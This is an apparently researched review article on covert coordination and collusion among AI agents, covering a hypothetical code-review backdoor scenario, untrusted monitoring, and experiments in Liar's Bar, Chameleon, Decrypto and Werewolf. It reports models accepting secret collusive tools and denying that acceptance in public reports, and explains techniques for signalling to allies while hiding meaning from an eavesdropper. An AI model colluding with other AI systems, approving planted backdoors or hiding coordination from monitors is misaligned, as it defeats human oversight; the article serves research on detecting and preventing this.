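# Covert coordination among AI agents: evidence from games, markets and oversight

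## What covert coordination is and what an experiment must show

Covert coordination among AI agents occurs when two or more agents adjust their actions to one another and hide the plan, or the alliance itself, from an observer. An agent here is a language model that acts over many steps by sending messages, making moves in a game or using tools such as a code editor. Research on the subject draws on game theory and the economics of cartels. It now matters in practice because companies have AI agents check the work of other AI agents. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a team of agents that reviews nearly every code change at the company, where the amount of code per engineer had tripled in a year. Tarre's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that a model called GPT-5.4 Thinking reads the sessions of OpenAI's internal coding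 agents after they end and passes suspicious ones to people.

In a simple version of such an arrangement, one copy of a model writes code, a second copy reviews each change, and an engineer reads the log. One day the first copy adds a line that lets anyone with a certain password skip the login check. The second copy approves the change and logs "no issues found". The engineer can't tell from this whether the reviewer overlooked the line, took it for a harmless testing shortcut, or recognised it as a backdoor and approved it anyway.

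### Four steps

If the two copies coordinated, four things happened. The reviewer recognised the writer as an ally, meaning an agent whose success also serves the reviewer's goal. The two settled on a plan, either by exchanging messages or by each working out what the other would do. They carried it out, with the writer planting the line and the reviewer approving it. They also hid it from the observer, in this case the engineer. Hiding it can be hard, because the review has to look normal, and so does the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it acts) if the engineer reads it.

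Agents can succeed at one step of covert coordination and fail at the next. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) audited teams of agents for collusion and had to distinguish direct, hidden and attempted cases, because the evidence in the agents' conversations did not always match the evidence in their actions.

Few experiments test all four steps at once. If the rules of a game tell two players that they are teammates, the experiment doesn't test recognition, and giving them a private chat removes much of the difficulty of planning. *Model Organisms of Collusion* (Rivera, Spiesberger and colleagues, 2026) left the models even less to work out. It trained two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, to commit five kinds of misbehaviour and to approve the same five when acting as reviewer. Because training had already taught both behaviours, the reviewer needed no signal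 from the writer. The study was designed to test how well retraining repairs a colluding reviewer, so it leaves open whether ordinary models would ever arrive at such an arrangement.

The arithmetic matters when reading success rates. Suppose that agents left to themselves recognise an ally in 20% of cases, that half of those pairs then settle on a plan, and that 90% of the pairs with a plan carry it out unnoticed. An experiment that supplies the ally and the plan will report 90%. The rate for the whole sequence is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 9%. (These figures are invented; nobody has measured the full chain for a deployed system.)

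### Collusion as a change in payoffs

Coordination among AI agents can be harmless, and the people deploying them usually want it. Collusion is coordination that benefits the participants at someone else's expense. The most widely used formal definition comes from *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, 2023), which uses games where several players act over many steps and each sees only part of the situation.

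The definition compares two ways of playing the same game. Call the baseline π and the suspect way of playing π′, where each symbol covers the strategies of all the players together, and write U(π) for the payoff a player can expect on average under π. Then π′ is "weakly collusive" relative to π if there is a group of at least two members and a separate group of at least one victim such that

- U(π′) > U(π) for every member, and
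- U(π′) < U(π) for every victim.

It is "strongly collusive" if π and π′ are also both Nash equilibria, meaning that no player could do better by changing its own strategy alone.

A made-up card game with four players illustrates the definition. The winner of each game takes 40 points. When all four play for themselves, each wins a quarter of the time and so expects 10 points per game.

| How they play | A | B | C | D | Are A and B colluding? |
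|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: everyone alone | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | (reference) |
| A and B show each other their cards | 14 | 14 | 6 | 6 | Yes, against C and D |
| The same, but A and B go after D only | 13 | 13 | 10 | 4 | Yes, against D; C is a bystander |
| B throws its own games to help A | 18 | 7 | 8 | 7 | No, because B's payoff falls |
| A and B try a plan and it backfires | 8 | 8 | 12 | 12 | No |
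| A and B cooperate and the prize grows to 46 | 12 | 12 | 11 | 11 | No, because nobody loses |

In the second row, A and B each win 35% of games instead of 25%, which gives them 0.35 × 40 = 14 points each. C and D each drop to 15% of games and 6 points.

The fourth row doesn't meet the definition because the table records each agent's own payoff, even though B's sacrifice is a clear case of working together. If A and B both care about their combined score, which rises from 20 to 25, the pair does meet it. The same problem is common with hidden teams, where a player may accept elimination so that its side wins, and it would arise with two copies of a model that pursue the same goal. The payoffs have to reflect what the agents are pursuing, which experimenters often have to guess for a language model.

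Payoffs alone can't establish that anyone coordinated. When A and B's plan backfired, they lost and C and D gained. Taken literally, the definition counts this as C and D colluding against A and B, although C and D only kept playing while their opponents blundered.

They are also noisy. An honest pair wins half its games on average, but over 20 games it will win 14 or more by luck about one time in seventeen, and 14 is how many the card-sharing pair should expect to win. Over 100 games the card-sharing pair should expect 70 wins, and an honest pair will win that many or more less than once in ten thousand tries.

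Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, applied the definition to a real four-player game, Liar's Bar. A player lays cards face down and claims that they match a target card, and only the next player may challenge the claim. Two of the four players got a secret channel partway through a run of 50 games. They averaged 31.80 points per game with the channel, against 10.33 in matching runs without it, while the other two averaged 3.06, against 3.89. Both inequalities hold, though the victims' loss is small. The future allies outscored the others by more than two to one even in the runs without a channel, so the evidence of collusion is the change from that baseline rather than the gap between the pairs. Zeng and Rudzicz also found evidence of the mechanism. The allies' challenge rate dropped from 97.6% to 30.7%, and about three quarters of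 their private messages contained a promise not to challenge each other.

### Does collusion have to be secret?

Foxabbott and colleagues left secret agreement and the intention to collude out of their definition of collusion, though the everyday word includes both. They reasoned that the harm is the same without secrecy, and that one shouldn't have to assume that software has intentions. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) object that the definition still relies on intention, because payoffs presuppose that each agent has known and consistent preferences, and it isn't clear that language models do. They prefer to let the operator decide which actions count as harmful. They also require some communication among the colluding agents, and count watching another agent's past moves as communication.

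Other definitions require secrecy. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) defines collusion as secret coordination that departs from the rules the system's designer intended. By contrast, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for any unwanted cooperation between AI systems. *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, defends this looser usage by pointing to a problem with the payoff definition. When an AI monitor and a human auditor catch a misbehaving agent and shut it down, that definition counts them as colluders and the agent as their victim. A reader replied that every dictionary treats collusion as a secret agreement. The essayist answered that people had freely used the word for the OpenAI agents that shared message boards in 2026, even though those agents made little effort to hide from humans.

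It seems better to treat collusion and covertness as separate properties than to choose between them. Sellers can collude openly by matching each other's high prices, and friends planning a surprise party keep their plans secret without colluding. An experiment on covert collusion therefore has to measure both whether the agents cause harm and whether they hide their coordination.

### Capability and propensity

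The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* distinguishes what a system can do (its capability) from what it tends to do (its propensity). Instructing an agent to collude tests its capability, but testing its propensity requires leaving it a real choice. The result then depends heavily on how the choice is presented.

Before the games described above, Zeng and Rudzicz offered twelve models a secret channel or secret strategic hints, told them that the tool was unfair to the other players, and let them decline. Ten models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time, while Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every offer. But when the offer still described a private, exclusive channel and no longer mentioned unfairness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it every time and Qwen2.5-72B accepted it 58% of the time. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol accepted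 the channel 6% of the time when the offer mentioned unfairness and every time when it didn't. A model's measured propensity to collude therefore depends on how the offer is worded. Even when an agent is free to decline, the offer gives it the idea of colluding, which an agent in an ordinary workplace would have to come up with by itself.

### Assigned and inferred alliances

In an assigned alliance, the rules or instructions name the allies. In an inferred one, an agent has to work out who would cooperate with it, and it can choose wrongly. Zeng and Rudzicz let each model pick a partner from a list, and the secret-hint tool worked only if the partner consented. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of secret hints but failed to recognize which models would cooperate. It chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 97% of the time, and Claude refused every invitation, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's attempts led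 to a working alliance.

Covert coordination might be easier for two agents that run on the same underlying model, a same-model pair. Hammond and colleagues describe an old argument from decision theory about the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. A player who faces a near-copy of itself may reason that the copy will make the same choice it does, and so cooperate. Agents that reasoned this way could settle on a plan without communicating.

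Copies of one model behave alike because they had the same training, so their actions may match without either copy recognising the other. One way to separate recognition from the effect of shared training is to keep the task fixed and vary what the agent knows about its partner: that it is a copy of the agent, a different model or a person. If the agent's behaviour doesn't change, there is no evidence that it treats a copy as an ally.

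### Private channels and public signals

Allied agents may coordinate through a private channel that only they can read, through open conversation with a second meaning, or tacitly, using no messages, only moves or prices that everyone can see. Language models can also hide messages in text that reads as ordinary prose.

A private channel lets the allies talk in secret, but it also lets them talk more, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their audits can't fully separate the two effects. A comparison group with the same amount of extra talk in public would help. Even then, the messages may not have caused the harm. Rose and colleagues first define collusion so that removing a message would have stopped the harmful action. They then settle for a correlation between messages and actions because investigators often can't rerun events, though experimenters in a laboratory usually can.

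Experiments can test concealment separately. Zeng and Rudzicz asked agents that had accepted a secret tool to state in a public report whether they had accepted it. Agents denied it in 72 of 456 such continuations. The denials came from three of four recent models, almost always when the observer could see only the report and not the record. Claude Sonnet 5 denied it in every report-only case, but it mostly denied accepting fair tools too, so its answers are poor evidence that it was trying to protect an alliance. The two OpenAI models denied accepting collusive tools but not fair ones, though the fair-tool comparison rested on a handful of cases.

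### The untrusted monitor

The reviewer in the opening example is an untrusted monitor, a capable model that checks another model's work although nobody has established that it is honest. The Alignment Forum's *Untrusted monitoring* notes that the monitor is usually another instance of the model it checks, so it can follow complicated behaviour that a weaker, trusted model would miss. Such safety designs assume non-collusion, meaning that the monitor will not deliberately help the model it checks.

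Whether agents coordinate deliberately is difficult to test. Rivera and colleagues define collusion by a monitor as recognising misbehaviour and reporting it as acceptable. The definition has to include recognition because monitors also approve misbehaviour by mistake. Before any training in collusion, their two models approved between 71% and 79% of the items in which an AI gave advice that would sabotage safety research, and these approvals were errors on hard material. Rivera and colleagues therefore counted an approval of sabotage as collusion only when the monitor's written reasoning had first identified the sabotage. This standard works as long as the monitor writes down what it has noticed.

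## Chameleon and Decrypto: signalling to allies while an opponent listens

Allies who can talk only in public have to make each message clear to each other but obscure to an opponent who is listening. If the two copies in the code-review example tried to agree on a backdoor through comments that the engineer also reads, a plain comment would expose them, but the reviewer might not understand a cryptic one. Two party games let researchers score how well players handle this trade-off. In Chameleon, players who share a secret word hint at it to recognise one another, while a player who doesn't know the word tries to work it out. In Decrypto, one partner sends the other a short code through public hints, and an opponent tries to read it. Allies in both games can communicate only in public, unlike the hidden team in Werewolf, which confers in private each night.

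Players in both games know from the rules that an alliance exists. The games therefore test how well allies can hide what they mean, but not whether they can hide the alliance itself.

### The rules of Chameleon

Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu (2025), in *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?*, had language models play a slightly simplified version of the board game. Four players see a category and 16 possible secret words. Three of them, the informed players, learn which word is the secret one. The fourth, the chameleon, doesn't, and the informed players don't know which of the others that is. The players take turns in random order, and each gives a one-word clue after hearing the earlier ones. Then all four vote at once on who the chameleon is. (The board game has a discussion before the vote, which this version leaves out.)

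The chameleon wins if the group votes for the wrong player. If the group votes for the chameleon, the chameleon can still win by guessing the secret word in one try. The informed players therefore have to catch the chameleon while keeping the word from it.

In one game, the category was historical periods, the secret was the industrial revolution, and the four clues were "factory", "steam", "textiles" and "coal". Anyone with the list of 16 periods, which included the Bronze Age, the Cold War and the Roaring Twenties, could have identified the secret after the first clue. A chameleon speaking last could also have given "coal" as a clue without knowing the secret. Obvious clues help the chameleon both work out the answer and blend in.

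### How well the informed players can do

If the informed players ignore the secret, all give the same meaningless clue and all vote for whoever spoke first, they catch the chameleon one time in four. A chameleon with no information then guesses the secret wrong 15 times in 16, so the informed players win 1/4 × 15/16, or about 23%, of games. Any sensible use of the secret should beat this.

To work out what sensible play looks like, Karabag and colleagues assumed that the informed players agree on a strategy beforehand and that the chameleon knows the strategy but not the word. Players in the real game make no such agreement. Karabag and colleagues defend the assumption partly by arguing that copies of one model share knowledge and ways of reasoning, which comes close to having a common plan.

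Consider first a cautious strategy, in which the clues are nearly the same whatever the secret is. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero when they match. If the distributions of clues for any two secret words are at most α apart on this measure, then with N players and K words

P(informed players win) ≤ 1/N + ((N − 1)/N²) × √((K − 1)α/K).

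With four players, 16 words and α = 0.01, the limit is about 27%. The chameleon can draw its clue from the average of all the distributions, which leaves the voters almost no way to distinguish it from the other players.

At the other extreme, each secret word has its own distinctive clues. The chameleon can compare the clues it has heard with those each candidate word would have produced and choose the best match. Karabag and colleagues proved that the informed players' chance of winning then shrinks exponentially as the number of players grows. Their bound is loose for small groups, however. With four players and 16 words, it allows a win rate as high as 64% when the clue distributions for any two words overlap by a quarter, so experiments are needed to show how much a revealing clue reduces their chance of winning in a game of this size.

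The best strategy they analysed lies in between. In a game with 15 words and four players, each player announces a set of words that might still be the secret. The first names 12 words, the second keeps 9 of those, the third 6 and the fourth 3. An informed player always keeps the secret in the set. The chameleon has to cross out three words without knowing which are safe, and its chance of removing the secret rises from one in five if it speaks first to one in two if it speaks last.

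When that happens, the informed players immediately know who the chameleon is, and those who haven't spoken yet pass to avoid revealing more. The chameleon can infer that the secret is among the three words it crossed out, but it must still guess which one. If nobody crosses out the secret, everyone votes for the first speaker. Across all cases, the informed players win about 35% of the time. In larger games, their chance of winning shrinks like log(N)/N, more slowly than the 1/N rate for the strategy that ignores the secret.

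No ordinary clue can pick out a set of words this exactly, but some come close. For the industrial revolution, the clue "metal" would also have fit the Bronze Age and the Iron Age while ruling out most of the list.

### How the models played

Karabag and colleagues ran 100 games for each line-up. In the table below, all four players run on the same model, and the last row shows what the players would get by ignoring the secret.

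| Model | Informed players won | They caught the chameleon | A caught chameleon guessed the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0% | 64% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2% | 58% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% | 57% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 6% | 66% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6% | 44% | 86% |
| Qwen3 32B | 11% | 38% | 71% |
| Ignoring the secret | 23% | 25% | 6% |

Every model would have done better by giving no information. The informed players were fairly good at recognising one another, since they caught the chameleon well above the 25% expected by chance. They lost because they had also revealed the word to the chameleon. Changing the number of players didn't help. With Llama 3.1 70B, the informed players won 14% of three-player games and 3% of eight-player games, but would have won 31% and 12% if they had ignored the secret.

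GPT-5 was the strongest model in the test and its informed players did worst, because a GPT-5 chameleon was so good at reading clues. It was also harder to spot. GPT-4o players caught a GPT-4o chameleon in 66% of games and a GPT-5 chameleon in only 43%. A more capable model might be expected to give subtler clues as well, but here the gain went to the listener. (GPT-5 played with its reasoning effort set to low, and 16 of its 100 games were invalid.)

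The first clue alone was usually enough to reveal the secret word. When Karabag and colleagues showed a GPT-4.1 chameleon only the first informed player's clue, it named the secret about 85% of the time, compared with about 95% when it saw all three clues. Even a crude method that counted how often a clue and a candidate word appeared together on web pages found the secret from one GPT-4o clue about 40% of the time.

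Later clues gave away less. Karabag and colleagues suggest that the models noticed how much they had already revealed and became more careful. Alternatively, the first speaker may have already used the most obvious clue.

### Concealment as a direction inside the model

Being guarded left a simple trace in the models' internal activity. Before it produces a word, a language model turns its input into long lists of numbers, called hidden states. Karabag and colleagues told informed players how open to be, on a scale from 1 (cryptic) to 10 (highly revealing), and recorded the hidden states in the middle layers just before the model gave its clue. Over 700 games, they looked for the directions in which these states varied most. Along the first of these directions, the states were ordered by the level in the instruction. Concealment is a linear direction in the sense that moving along one straight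 line through the space of hidden states corresponds to being more or less open.

When it wasn't told how open to be, Llama 3.1 70B gave clues at around openness level 6, but they still gave the word away most of the time. Karabag and colleagues think this suggests that the model was trying to balance revealing and concealing the word, and underestimated how much others could infer.

A pattern in hidden states might not influence what a model does, so they also changed the states directly. They took the average state at level 3, subtracted the average state at level 9, and added a multiple of the result to the hidden state while the model chose its clue. This technique, called steering, changed Llama's clues for the secret word "pizza" from "cheese", "Italy" and "oven" to "herb", "mushroom" and "yeast".

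Steering protected the secret word better than telling the model to be cryptic did. The share of caught Llama chameleons that guessed the word fell from 86% to 68% with the instruction and to 48% with steering. But with steering, the informed players also caught the chameleon less often, in 21% of games rather than 44%. Some of the new clues were too obscure to help an ally, such as "vessel" for Burger King. The informed players' win rate rose from 6% to 11%, which could be luck in samples of about a hundred games. Steering did somewhat better with Qwen3 32B. The informed players still caught the chameleon about as often as before, and their win rate rose from 11% to 18%. Against a GPT-5 chameleon, steering barely helped either model.

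The experiment is good evidence that the direction affects how much a model reveals. It's weaker evidence that the models have a hidden ability to play the game well, because they needed clues that were obscure to the chameleon in particular, and steering made the clues more obscure to everyone.

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, the same three researchers later tested whether models work out more about the other players than they report (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026). They trained simple classifiers to identify the chameleon from the hidden states of three open models. The classifiers were right more often than the models were when asked directly. For the secret word, the models did better when asked directly, which the researchers attributed to the cruder method they had to use for reading words from hidden states. Models also often failed to choose the move that their internal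 information favoured.

In experiments on whether agents recognise their allies, an agent that names the wrong player when asked may still carry information about who its ally is. A classifier can show that this information exists, but not that the agent uses it.

### Chameleon with newer models

*SNEAK* (Avsian and Heck, March 2026) reduces Chameleon to a single clue and tests newer models. A model sees a category, a list of 10 to 12 words and the secret word, and writes a clue of up to five words. A simulated ally, who knows the secret word, has to pick out the clue from among five decoys written without knowledge of that word. A simulated chameleon has to name the secret word from the clue. Utility measures how well the ally does and leakage measures how well the chameleon does, both on a scale from 0 (chance) to 100 (certainty). Each clue's combined score is utility × (1 − leakage), with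 both converted to fractions.

For the secret word "hat", "rabbit" is a good clue because someone who knows the word thinks of a magician, while someone who doesn't learns little from it. For "dog" in a list of animals, "fetch" has a utility of 100 but a leakage of 99.9, so it scores almost nothing.

| Who or what wrote the clue | Utility | Leakage | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (best of three answers) | 91 | 34 | 59 |
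| Gemma-3-27B | 92 | 59 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88 | 69 | 22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63 | 50 | 21 |
| A synonym for the category | 31 | 8 | 28 |
| A synonym for the secret word | 76 | 71 | 12 |

(The combined scores are averages over individual clues, so they aren't the product of the other two columns.) A synonym for the category, which reveals almost nothing about the secret, beat GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, much as saying nothing beat every model in the full game.

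The gap between people and models is less certain than it looks, because Avsian and Heck kept the best of three human answers for each word but gave each model a single attempt. The instructions also differed, and a model that followed its own faithfully would leak more. Models were told that the clue should "strongly hint" at the secret and were asked to think about what set the secret apart from the other words. People were told to make the word hard to guess for someone who didn't know it, and to avoid naming its most distinctive feature if that made the answer obvious.

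Having models write a clue and then a second clue based on the first also changed the scores. Gemma's combined score rose from 35 to 41 and Qwen3-235B's from 26 to 34, though GPT-5.4 gained less than two points. The scores measure what models do with a particular prompt, and better prompting or training could raise them.

Restoring the discussion before the vote revealed another way that players leak the secret word. *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) included Chameleon among 22 games and tested ten models, most of them small. Five of the ten sometimes gave the secret word itself as their clue. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o never did, but GPT-5-mini named it in the discussion in 70% of its games and GPT-4o in 96%. In one game, the GPT-5-mini players gave the clues "scrum", "tackle", "ruck" and "lineout", and then one of them explained that all four pointed to rugby, the secret word. A caught chameleon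 guessed the word in 63% of games, compared with 15% when nobody had named it.

The models kept the secret while giving clues but then gave it away while justifying their suspicions. The prompt may have contributed, because it listed the chameleon among the players in the discussion but didn't warn the others that the chameleon would read their messages. An agent colluding at work would similarly have to keep its secret in every explanation and summary it wrote, as well as in the message to its ally.

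Clues also don't prove membership if an outsider can copy them. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model trained on other social games and tested on Chameleon. Playing as the chameleon, the model repeated an informed player's clue and accusation. All five players, including the accused, voted for an innocent player whose clue had been "south".

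### A turn of Decrypto

In Decrypto, players know who their allies are from the start, so the game is mainly about how they communicate. Lupu, Willi and Foerster (2025), in *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, adapted the board game for three players. Two partners, Alice and Bob, share four secret keywords, numbered 1 to 4, that stay the same throughout the game. Eve, the eavesdropper, doesn't know the keywords.

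Suppose the keywords are

1. star
2. jazz
3. thunder
4. plane

In Decrypto, Alice draws the code 2-3-4 and has to give three public hints in that order, one each for the keywords jazz, thunder and plane. She says "bass, Zeus, takeoff". Bob matches the hints to the keywords and answers 2-3-4. Eve can't see the keywords, so on the first turn she can only guess. There are 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 possible codes with three different digits, so she is right one time in 24.

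After Bob and Eve have both guessed, everyone learns the code. Eve now knows that "bass" belongs to 2, "Zeus" to 3 and "takeoff" to 4. If Alice later says "lightning" for thunder, Eve can match it with "Zeus" and choose 3 without working out the keyword. As these clues accumulate, Alice's codes become easier for Eve to intercept. Eve wins if she intercepts two codes or if Bob misreads two, and Alice and Bob win if they last eight turns.

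Alice's best defence is to keep changing the sense in which she uses a keyword. Using the same keywords, Lupu and colleagues give the example hints "two, clone, AC/DC" for the code 4-1-3. A plane in geometry has two dimensions, users of the software site GitHub can both "clone" and "star" a project, and AC/DC recorded "Thunderstruck". If Eve had seen only "bass, Zeus, takeoff", she might well match "AC/DC" with "bass", since both suggest music, and get the code wrong. The hints work only if Bob also knows these facts, and Alice has to judge correctly whether he does.

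### Why Bob must model what Alice believes about Eve

Psychologists call the ability to reason about what others know and believe theory of mind. Lupu and colleagues use a Bayesian model of communication, the Rational Speech Act framework, to show where players use this ability in the game. In this model, a listener infers a message's meaning by asking what the speaker would have said for each possible meaning.

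They begin with an imaginary literal listener, who knows the keywords and treats every code that fits the hints as equally likely. Write P_Lit(m | u) for the probability that this listener gives to code m after hearing hints u, and P_Eve(m | u) for the probability that Eve guesses m. The value to Alice of giving hints u for code m is

U(u, m) = β log P_Lit(m | u) + ε log(1 − P_Eve(m | u)).

The first term rewards being understood, and the second rewards keeping Eve from the code. The weights β and ε, each between 0 and 1, reflect how much a misunderstanding and an interception, respectively, would matter on this turn. Alice chooses each hint with probability proportional to exp(λU). A larger λ makes her pick the best hints more consistently.

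Bob reverses this. When all codes are equally likely beforehand, his belief after hearing the hints is

P_Bob(m | u) ∝ P_Lit(m | u)^(λβ) × (1 − P_Eve(m | u))^(λε).

The last factor is there because Alice took Eve into account when she chose the hints. To interpret them, Bob has to estimate how likely Alice thought Eve was to guess each code.

The hints "fusion, Zeus, pilot" fit both 1-3-4, because nuclear fusion powers stars, and 2-3-4, because jazz fusion is a style of music. The literal listener gives each code 50%. Suppose Alice has already used "sun" for star, and would expect Eve to guess 1-3-4 with 60% probability and 2-3-4 with 10% (invented figures). With β, ε and λ all set to 1, Bob's weights are 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 for 1-3-4 and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for 2-3-4, so he should believe 2-3-4 with about 69% probability. If Alice had meant star, she would probably have avoided a hint that Eve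 could connect with "sun".

On the eighth and last turn, if Eve has not yet intercepted a code, one interception can't make Alice and Bob lose the game. Then ε is zero, the last factor disappears, and Bob is back to 50%.

Alice also needs to predict Eve accurately. Lupu and colleagues show that even a perfectly rational Alice, whose partner understands every hint, does worse when she predicts Eve wrongly. She chooses the hint that looks safest to her, but the outcome depends on how likely Eve actually is to see through it.

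### Human pairs and model pairs

Lupu and colleagues recorded ten games in which pairs of people played against Llama 3.1 70B as Eve. The partners took turns at one computer and saw the same instructions as the models. The human pairs won four of the ten.

To compare models with human decoders, the researchers replayed these games with a model as Bob. They kept the human Alice's hints and Eve's original guesses, and ran each set of ten games three times. GPT-4o won one of its 30 replays (about 3%), DeepSeek-R1 won two (7%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking won five (17%). The smaller Llama 3.1 8B won none.

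Chance could easily produce the gap between the humans' four wins in ten games and Claude's five in thirty, but it is less likely to explain the gap between the humans and GPT-4o. The replays also put models at a disadvantage, because a human Alice could adjust her hints to how her human partner had understood earlier ones, but not to the model that later replaced him. Lupu and colleagues don't present the ten games as a representative measure of human ability.

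As in Chameleon, the models were better at reading hints than at giving hints that only an ally could read. When the researchers replaced Eve, the eavesdropper, with DeepSeek-R1 or Claude 3.7, the human pairs won only 20% of the replays against either model. Eve also won the great majority of games in which models played all three roles.

In one game, Alice, played by Llama 3.1 8B, had already hinted at "house" with "dwelling", "abode", "mansion" and "residence". Eve had intercepted one code, so another interception would end the game. Alice's next hint was "shelter". According to the model's written reasoning, the hint was meant to differ from the earlier ones, but it was another near-synonym and just as easy for Eve to match.

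The wording of the prompt doesn't seem to explain such play. Lupu and colleagues tried 625 combinations of prompts with two Llama models, and model size affected the results much more than wording did.

All of these models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are not an estimate of what current models can do. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, still cites the 2025 findings in its account of Decrypto.

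### Predicting the eavesdropper

In a separate experiment, Lupu and colleagues tested whether Alice had taken Eve's position into account by asking her, after she had given her hints, to predict Eve's guess. Eve intercepted about 52% of the codes, but as Alice, every model except Llama 3.1 70B predicted an interception on nearly every turn, including the first, when Eve could only guess blindly.

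When the keywords were hill, library, material and marriage, Claude 3.7 hinted at the code 1-4-3 with "slope, ceremony, fabric". In its written reasoning, it then mistakenly listed the keywords among the things Eve knew, and so concluded that Eve would solve the code. OpenAI's o1 made the same prediction even when a modified prompt stated that Eve did not know the keywords. Llama correctly reasoned that Eve's first guess would be random, although its predictions were less accurate overall.

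Lupu and colleagues count this as two failures. The models didn't reason from Eve's position, and if they really expected an interception, they should have chosen other hints. The second criticism assumes that a model already expected the interception when it chose its hints. But it was asked for a prediction only afterwards, and may not have formed one until then. The researchers suspect that training on problems with one checkable solution makes reasoning models more likely to give a definite answer, but they didn't test this.

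Another Decrypto test is adapted from developmental psychology, where a child learns that a sweets box holds pencils and then has to say what another child would expect to find. In this version, Eve guesses the four keywords, sees the real ones, and then has to say what a second interceptor who hasn't seen them would have guessed. Most models usually avoided giving the real keywords. But on the stricter test of repeating their own earlier guess, they succeeded at most 10% of the time, though another interceptor could reasonably have guessed four different words.

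Good results on such tests wouldn't show how a model achieves them. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) traced success on simple stories about false beliefs to a general mechanism that detects when two states of affairs differ. Its results don't show whether the models also reason about minds. The distinction may matter little for covert signalling, as long as the mechanism tracks what the eavesdropper doesn't know.

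### Copies of one model

Lupu and colleagues found that pairs of copies of the same language model did no better at Decrypto than mixed pairs, even though Alice could consider how she would interpret a hint and Bob, running on the same model, should interpret it the same way. The frequency of misunderstandings depended mainly on which model played Bob.

In one game with two copies of Llama 3.1 8B as Alice and Bob, Alice gave "biology" as a hint for "cell". Bob matched it to "mother", another of the four keywords, and got the code wrong. Although the copies had the same training, Alice was looking for a word that went with "cell", while Bob had to choose among all four keywords. Nothing made Alice check her hint against the other three.

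Lupu and colleagues wrote simple programs that did have this advantage. The programs use a word embedding, a table that assigns each word a point in space so that words used in similar ways are close together. For each digit, the program playing Alice picks a random hint from the K words closest to that digit's keyword, excluding any that are closer to another keyword. The program playing Bob matches each hint to the closest keyword, so it is always right when both programs use the same table.

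A larger K allows more distant hints, which are harder for Eve to interpret but can still be decoded by Bob if he has the same table. If his table is different, he often misreads them. For example, the 50th closest word to "fire" in an embedding called GloVe is "oil", which isn't among the 1,000 closest in another, called Word2Vec. When K exceeded 128, most games between mismatched programs ended in misunderstandings. With K set to 16, the hints were ordinary enough for mismatched programs to play well together, and they did better than all the language models tested.

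The matching programs succeeded because they shared both a table of associations and a rule for choosing and reading hints. Two copies of a language model share the associations, but they don't automatically agree on a rule for using them. The result covers four language models in one game. It doesn't apply directly to copies that set prices in a market, where the moves are numbers and there may be nothing to decode.

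Newer models can coordinate well through ordinary meaning. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) tested partners with no prior agreement in Hint-Guess, a cooperative game in which one player hints and the other guesses. In every game across four scenarios that required players to infer implied meaning, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the hint a person would expect and won. However, language models did poorly on a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game with tightly limited hints. Hint-Guess also has no eavesdropper, and a hint that any person would understand would help Eve too.

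A correct answer doesn't prove that two copies of a model share a private code. In an example from *For Your Eyes Only* (2026), one copy of gpt-oss-120b tried to mark the target word by giving its description as many words as the target had letters. It did the same for the other candidate word, so the word count couldn't distinguish the two. The other copy still chose correctly, but it relied on meaning instead of the count.

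Training could give copies the rule they lack. In other cooperative games, agents that learned from scratch through self-play developed their own conventions, which outsiders couldn't follow. Lupu and colleagues propose testing whether language models trained on Decrypto through self-play would do the same. If they did, copies could use distant hints as the matching programs do, and an eavesdropper with a different model would find those hints harder to interpret.

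## Mafia, Werewolf and Avalon: teams that hide among other players

Mafia, Werewolf and Avalon hide who is allied with whom, which everyone knows in Decrypto. A few players belong to a secret team and know one another, while the rest know only that such a team exists. Everyone talks and votes in public, so the hidden players have to sway the group without looking like a team. Mafia and Werewolf are the same game under two names, and their hidden players kill someone each night. In Avalon, the hidden players sabotage missions.

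### Where the hidden team can plan

Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, had language models play Werewolf in groups of nine. Three players are werewolves, and the others are a seer, a witch, a hunter and three villagers. At night, the wolves choose a victim, the seer learns whether one player is a wolf, and the witch may save the victim or poison someone. In the morning, everyone learns who died. The players then speak in turn and vote to exile one player. The wolves win when they make up half the remaining players, and the others win by eliminating every wolf.

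The wolves can talk privately only at night. By day, they have to coordinate through speeches and votes that everyone sees, so a wolf can't privately ask an ally to drop an accusation or warn it that the villagers have noticed a contradiction. Defending an ally may save it, but the defender comes under suspicion if the ally later turns out to be a wolf. Voting to exile an ally makes the voter look honest, but the team may lose a member.

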